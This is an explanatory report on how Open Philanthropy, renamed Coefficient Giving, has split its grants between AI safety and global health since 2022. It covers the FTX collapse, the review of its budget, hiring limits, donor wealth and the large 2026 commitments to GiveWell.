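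In October 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". The main reason, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), was that some people had thought the organisation opposed AI, or even technological progress in general. The organisation also thought that some of the most promising grants might help people secure very large benefits from AI, and the old name did not cover such grants.

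The change did not alter how staff chose grants. The vast majority of the work still aimed to prevent catastrophes. Open Philanthropy thought that markets neglect such prevention, competition between companies discourages it, and governments had been slow to act. But the stated scope had widened again. A fund for "navigating" AI could in principle support a project that makes a good future better without making a disaster less likely. A longtermist might want such a project, but the GCR label doesn't cover it.

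A month later Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and turned its programmes into funds. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) attributes the change to working with more donors besides Good Ventures. A donor can now join a fund for one cause without supporting the rest. The Lead Exposure Action Fund, which had raised over $125 million from a dozen partners to reduce lead poisoning, already worked this way. Each fund now has its own page, which lists featured grants and the donors who agree to be named.

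The 2018 plan was for one pair of donors dividing a single fortune while unsure what mattered most. Outside donors have often already decided what matters most to them. Berger wrote in March 2025 that their dollars are "not fungible", meaning that the organisation should not treat money given for one cause as available for another. When Coefficient Giving announced the funds, it accepted that partners' choices might produce a different overall split from the one it would consider best.

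Money can still move between causes indirectly. Suppose an outside donor gives $10 million to an AI fund, and Good Ventures responds by giving that fund $10 million less and spending the money on malaria nets. The AI fund ends up no larger, and the donor has in effect paid for the nets. Berger acknowledged this kind of risk and said the organisation had no clear principles for handling it yet, beyond being open with donors about it and any safeguards. The problem is limited for now because Good Ventures still provides most of the money. Other donors accounted for only about 15% of the money raised or directed in 2024, so the old question of how to divide Good Ventures' money still applied to most of the total.

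One newer rule openly sends value from AI work to global health. Coefficient Giving will donate any shares it receives from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial stake in those companies, which is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent. The rule does not depend on comparing the value of bed nets with that of AI safety.

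### What is left of the division

The two sides still exist. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving was recruiting for five GCR teams, including an executive team for the whole division, and GHW has its own executive director. Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that there are still "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". He says the usual aim is to equalise the return on the last dollar within causes and "sometimes across" them. This is compatible with the separate bars that Oehlsen defended in 2023.

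Coefficient Giving divided its capacity-building grants between the AI fund and a new Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund, which pays for work outside the AI and biosecurity funds, such as support for effective altruism groups. The capacity-building team kept the same staff and work, but no longer has a matching budget line. The division makes the AI label more accurate, but AI totals from before and after November 2025 may not be comparable, since the later ones can include capacity-building grants that the earlier ones left out.

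The research behind the buckets has shrunk more than the buckets themselves. In mid-2025 Open Philanthropy closed the team responsible for comparing causes within the GCR portfolio. Its last leader explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the team had "never really achieved product-market fit" and, despite its name, had done little of what most people would call cause prioritisation. Grantmakers in AI and biosecurity had wide remits, better contacts and more expertise, so the team mostly helped with their projects and tried to improve how they evaluated grants. GCR leaders decided that its members would be more useful elsewhere. The same approach worked better in GHW, where researchers can get further by reading a new literature and building a quantitative model.

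The worldview investigations team also ended in the second half of 2025, in its case because the members left for other jobs. Its former leader wrote that GCR no longer had much dedicated research capacity, although grantmaking there overlaps with research.

Another commenter doubted that closing the first team showed a decline in prioritisation, which is fair if the team was doing little of it. Closing both teams is stronger evidence of a decline, because the worldview team had been testing the AI forecast behind the large longtermist share. Programme staff can judge which AI grants are best, but they are poorly placed to judge whether AI deserves its share of funding, because their own budgets depend on the answer.

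Meanwhile, AI work has spread to both of the old buckets. In 2026 Coefficient Giving put US AI policy under the same managing director as its Abundance & Growth Fund, which works on housing, science and economic growth. It also opened a GHW call for proposals on AI, with $10 million to $30 million available. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* acknowledges that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth had not focused on the possibility that AI transforms the world. The suggested projects include helping poor countries collect taxes if AI reduces their revenue from taxing wages, and building the capacity to run clinical trials before AI produces many new treatments.

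GHW staff will judge these proposals by their expected effect on health and prosperity. The call covers large, abrupt changes but leaves catastrophes to the AI fund, so the boundary now depends partly on how bad the outcome would be. For example, applicants can seek GHW funding to protect African tax revenue from AI, but work to prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill people in the same countries goes to the GCR side, even though its benefits could be counted in GHW's own unit.

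## What has decided the amount going to AI since the 2022 review?

In 2022 Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half, and the other large funder of work on catastrophic risks collapsed. Until then, a shortage of good projects had limited AI grants more than the budget had. Berger wrote that the trade-offs were now "much more direct". That autumn Open Philanthropy decided to review the split. The review favoured AI, but the large increases in AI funding came only in 2025 and 2026, after Open Philanthropy had fixed some of its staffing problems and its donors had become richer.

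### The losses of 2022

Moskovitz held much of his wealth in Meta, Facebook's parent company, and the fall in its share price caused much of the loss. By March 2024 the assets had recovered about half of the loss, according to Berger, which left them about 25% below their level at the end of 2021.

The fall affected global health first. In mid-2022 Open Philanthropy cut its planned allocation to GiveWell's charities from $500 million to $350 million. It also roughly doubled the bar for Global Health and Wellbeing grants, so that each dollar had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year. The figure of $50 for a year of healthy life comes from this bar.

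Then, in November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major funder of AI safety and pandemic prevention through the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars to these causes eventually, a prediction Berger later called very wrong. Some of the fund's grantees never received the money it had promised them, and others had to return money they had received. Open Philanthropy helped some of them. It had paused new commitments to its own GCR portfolio, and lifted the pause early in 2023.

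The expectation of FTX's billions had already influenced Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, when money for reducing catastrophic risks looked abundant and its bar for grants was lower. After FTX collapsed, the grant no longer met the bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell the venue. Berger didn't think this alone was a big problem, since a funder that never makes such grants in good times is probably spending too little. He regretted the damage to other people's reputations more.

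### The case for moving money to catastrophic risks

The review was meant to produce a recommendation for Tuna and Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy first considered what happens to each portfolio when there is less money and the bar for funding has to rise. It thought that most GHW opportunities were about equally good and close to the bar, while GCR opportunities varied enormously. The table shows the effect with ten invented grants in each portfolio, scored in that portfolio's own units.

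| Side | Scores of ten possible grants | Funded at a bar of 8 | Funded at a bar of 10 | Funded at a bar of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHW | 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5, 11, 11.5, 12, 13 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| GCR | 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 20, 40, 80, 150, 300 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Raising the bar from 10 to 12 removes four of the six GHW grants but only one of the six GCR grants. If each grant is $10 million, GHW loses $40 million and GCR loses $10 million.

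This argument doesn't need a common unit, because raising both bars by the same proportion keeps whatever exchange rate the old split implied. For the same reason, it can't show that the old split was right. The argument also applies in reverse, so when assets grow and the bars fall, most of the extra money should go to GHW.

Open Philanthropy next considered the collapse of FTX, which it thought had cut expected future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. Where it lacks clear data, it assumes that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent there, so the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to total funding. If expected funding fell from $40 billion to $20 billion, for example, the next dollar would be worth twice as much. A drop of more than half should therefore have more than doubled the value of Open Philanthropy's own next dollar.

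But most of FTX's billions had never been given out as grants. While Open Philanthropy still expected that money, the same formula implied that its own GCR dollars were worth less than half as much as they would have been without FTX. Much of the increase therefore only corrected an earlier mistake. The increase was a good reason to return to the level of GCR spending that would have made sense without FTX, but a weaker reason to exceed that level.

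The last step concerned AI itself, which had become mainstream news after the release of ChatGPT. Berger reassessed it against Open Philanthropy's three criteria. AI risk was getting far more attention, but still very little money from other philanthropists. It had become more tractable, since governments were drafting laws and setting up AI safety institutes. Opinions inside the organisation differed on importance. Some of Berger's colleagues had already expected breakthroughs like these and were less surprised, but he came to expect more transformative outcomes and so put more weight on avoiding bad ones.

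### What the review decided

Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks (GCR) over the next few years, provided it could find enough good grants. It had raised its bar for GCR grants after FTX's collapse, partly to avoid repeating the "rashness and profligacy" of that period, and kept it there. The plan seemed feasible because the supply of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, fast enough to double in less than two years, although there were early signs of a slowdown. If the growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere, and it had not decided which.

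On the near-termist side, Open Philanthropy cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year, the same as in 2020, but planned to maintain or increase funding for its other Global Health and Wellbeing programmes. It thought it had found better opportunities of its own in areas such as health research and policy, and that GiveWell had attracted enough other donors to fund many of its best grants.

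Berger expected to revisit these decisions before the end of 2026. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a second review by early December, but it has changed most of them separately. It has halved the GHW bar, reversed the cut to GiveWell and increased AI spending well beyond the planned doubling.

### AI spending from 2023 to 2026

The review had little immediate effect on grants. Total giving rose to more than $750 million in 2023, but GCR grantmaking hardly increased, and Open Philanthropy concentrated on hiring.

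Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. Berger wrote in March 2025 that this was too slow and that Open Philanthropy was now "playing catchup". One cause was that it struggled to hire senior staff. A search for an experienced outsider to lead the technical work failed, and an internal candidate, Peter Favaloro, took over late in 2024. No one was clearly responsible for work on protecting AI models from theft, although Open Philanthropy had recognised its importance early.

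The other cause was Open Philanthropy's changing view of what technical grants could achieve. It had been disappointed by the results of its earlier ones, and it was slow to see that better models were making the work more promising. Researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems, and then test countermeasures. In early 2025 the technical team invited proposals in several areas, planning to spend at least $40 million within a few months, and simplified how it approved them. By the end of the year it had committed $157 million through more than 200 grants.

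Published totals for AI differ widely because they cover different work. The table uses figures from Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter and its September 2026 update.

| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | No figure |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
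| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

The second row is the best guide to the trend, but its description does not mention AI governance and policy. Published grants from Coefficient Giving's AI and GCR Opportunities funds total about $400 million for 2025. The extra $50 million or so probably includes governance grants and some non-AI work.

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in total in 2025, more than 50% more than the year before. That implies a 2024 total of around $700 million or less, so the work in the second row grew from about a quarter of all giving to about a third. That work and biosecurity together rose from $198 million to $416 million in one year.

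AI giving grew more in 2026 than Coefficient Giving had expected. In March, Berger warned that it might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could use more money later. By September, the organisation was on track to nearly triple its AI giving, and it had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

These are commitments, and large grants often pay for several years of work. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to do research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. The grant is about three and a half times what Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety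 in all of 2024. According to Resolution's post, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of it is fixed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

### Too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving still says that limited staff time is the main thing keeping it from doing more. In spring 2026 it expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It said that when it made one fewer hire, the money that person would have directed usually went unspent for another year. Candidates are scarce partly because AI companies want the same people and can pay them millions of dollars a year for safety work that many of the candidates consider just as useful.

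Critics have asked why money should go unspent when several established safety organisations could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving's staff replied that some of these groups want to depend less on a single funder, that others could spend more but not well enough to meet the bar for funding, and that some were waiting for someone to investigate them. The last reason partly supports the critics, since a quick, slightly careless grant to a group with a good record may be better than a careful one a year later.

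A typical global catastrophic risks (GCR) grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute took 12 days from the first conversation. Grants have also become much larger, and most of the GCR grants above $20 million it has ever made date from 2026. With larger grants, the same staff can move more money, but the results depend on fewer judgements.

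Creating new organisations reduces how much Coefficient Giving can spend now, because someone has to identify a gap, find a founder and help with the plan before there is anything to fund. Coefficient Giving thinks this work will give it better places to spend in 2027 and 2028, so it has to choose between that and spending more now.

### What the donors want

Tuna and Moskovitz influence both which kinds of AI work get money and the total. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several smaller areas and would not enter new causes by default. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made this decision, and it said its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many strategies. The areas it was leaving accounted for less than 5% of its annual giving, and less than 10% of any one programme, so the direct effect on the AI total was small.

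The effect on particular topics was larger. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on whether AI systems could have moral status, but Good Ventures declined to fund it. In 2025, Good Ventures became willing to consider such grants again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. In the meantime, a strong case under Open Philanthropy's own criteria would not have been enough for Good Ventures to fund these projects.

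The donors have generally pushed for more total spending. Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster, and its founders intend to give away virtually all their wealth in their lifetimes. In March 2025 Berger still said it was an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend much faster on AI risk. Since then, growth in Good Ventures' assets has made faster spending easier. By December 2025 they were up about 50% from the end of 2023, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025).

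Some of the couple's wealth came from AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and went public on 19 November 2026. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The stake could plausibly fund future grants, but nobody has shown publicly that it pays for the present growth in AI funding.

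Other donors may soon matter more. They provided over $200 million of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. In Smith's interview, Berger discusses an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, they would give close to $40 billion, four to five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending.

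Coefficient Giving is already spending more because it expects this money. Under the logarithmic rule from the 2022 review, later dollars are worth less if later funding grows a lot, so a funder should spend more of its own money early. Organisations also need time to hire and plan before they can use much larger grants.

One reason for caution is that Coefficient Giving made a similar forecast about FTX. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and other safety funders are heavily exposed to such a fall. AI safety groups could then lose much of their funding just when they had grown to depend on it. One commenter suggested that this may not matter much, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI progress had stalled, but share prices can fall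 without the technology slowing down.

### GiveWell's share grew too

The growth in AI funding since 2024 did not come from cuts to global health. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and seven months later it raised this to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). The main reason was again that it expected more money, which it admitted depended on "extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive.

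Coefficient Giving also lowered the GHW bar to its level before the 2022 losses, so it would now pay about $100 for a year of healthy life instead of $50. In the earlier illustration, $1 billion of AI work would then have to reduce extinction risk by 1 in 32,000, half as much as before, though Coefficient Giving has not used the lower bar in this way.

The surge fits the argument about clustered grants. GiveWell has many opportunities of similar quality, so a slightly lower bar allows much more spending. They are also easier to expand, because many deliver nets, vaccines or vitamins directly. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that its research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years. Coefficient Giving can give GiveWell hundreds of millions of dollars with little extra work of its own, but it has no outside evaluator of similar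 size for AI safety.

Within GHW, Coefficient Giving does try to compare returns directly. In 2025 it and GiveWell each scored a sample of the other's grants. They agreed closely about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own grants were roughly three times as high as GiveWell's estimates for them. Both organisations were measuring health and income, often with the same kinds of evidence. A comparison between malaria nets and alignment research would be much less certain.

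The people running GHW disagree about whether worldview diversification should affect its budget. Berger thinks GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants have modest extra value because they balance riskier work. Otis Reid, who leads GHW, thinks the comparison of returns already captures that benefit.

The forecast that supports a large AI budget also supports a larger global health budget, at least for the next few years. If advanced AI arrives soon and goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need far less aid, so aid is worth more now than later. Coefficient Giving calls this a secondary reason for its faster GHW spending.

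On 30 November 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures committed another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. Of this, $1.5 billion will go to GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion to its expanded malaria work over 2027 and 2028. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributes the increase mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster.

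It is hard to tell what share of the 2026 total AI will have received, because the available figures count money at different stages. In September, Coefficient Giving was on track to give away about $2 billion in the year. If the figures all counted money at the same stage, the $1 billion for AI and the $1 billion for GiveWell would use up that total, leaving nothing for biosecurity, farm animals or science. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded about $373 million of grants on GiveWell's recommendation in 2026, so much of the GiveWell money had not yet gone out. AI's share of the money paid out in 2026 may therefore be its largest ever. But the $4.5 billion promised to GiveWell for 2026 to 2028 is more than four times what Coefficient Giving expected in September to commit to AI in 2026.
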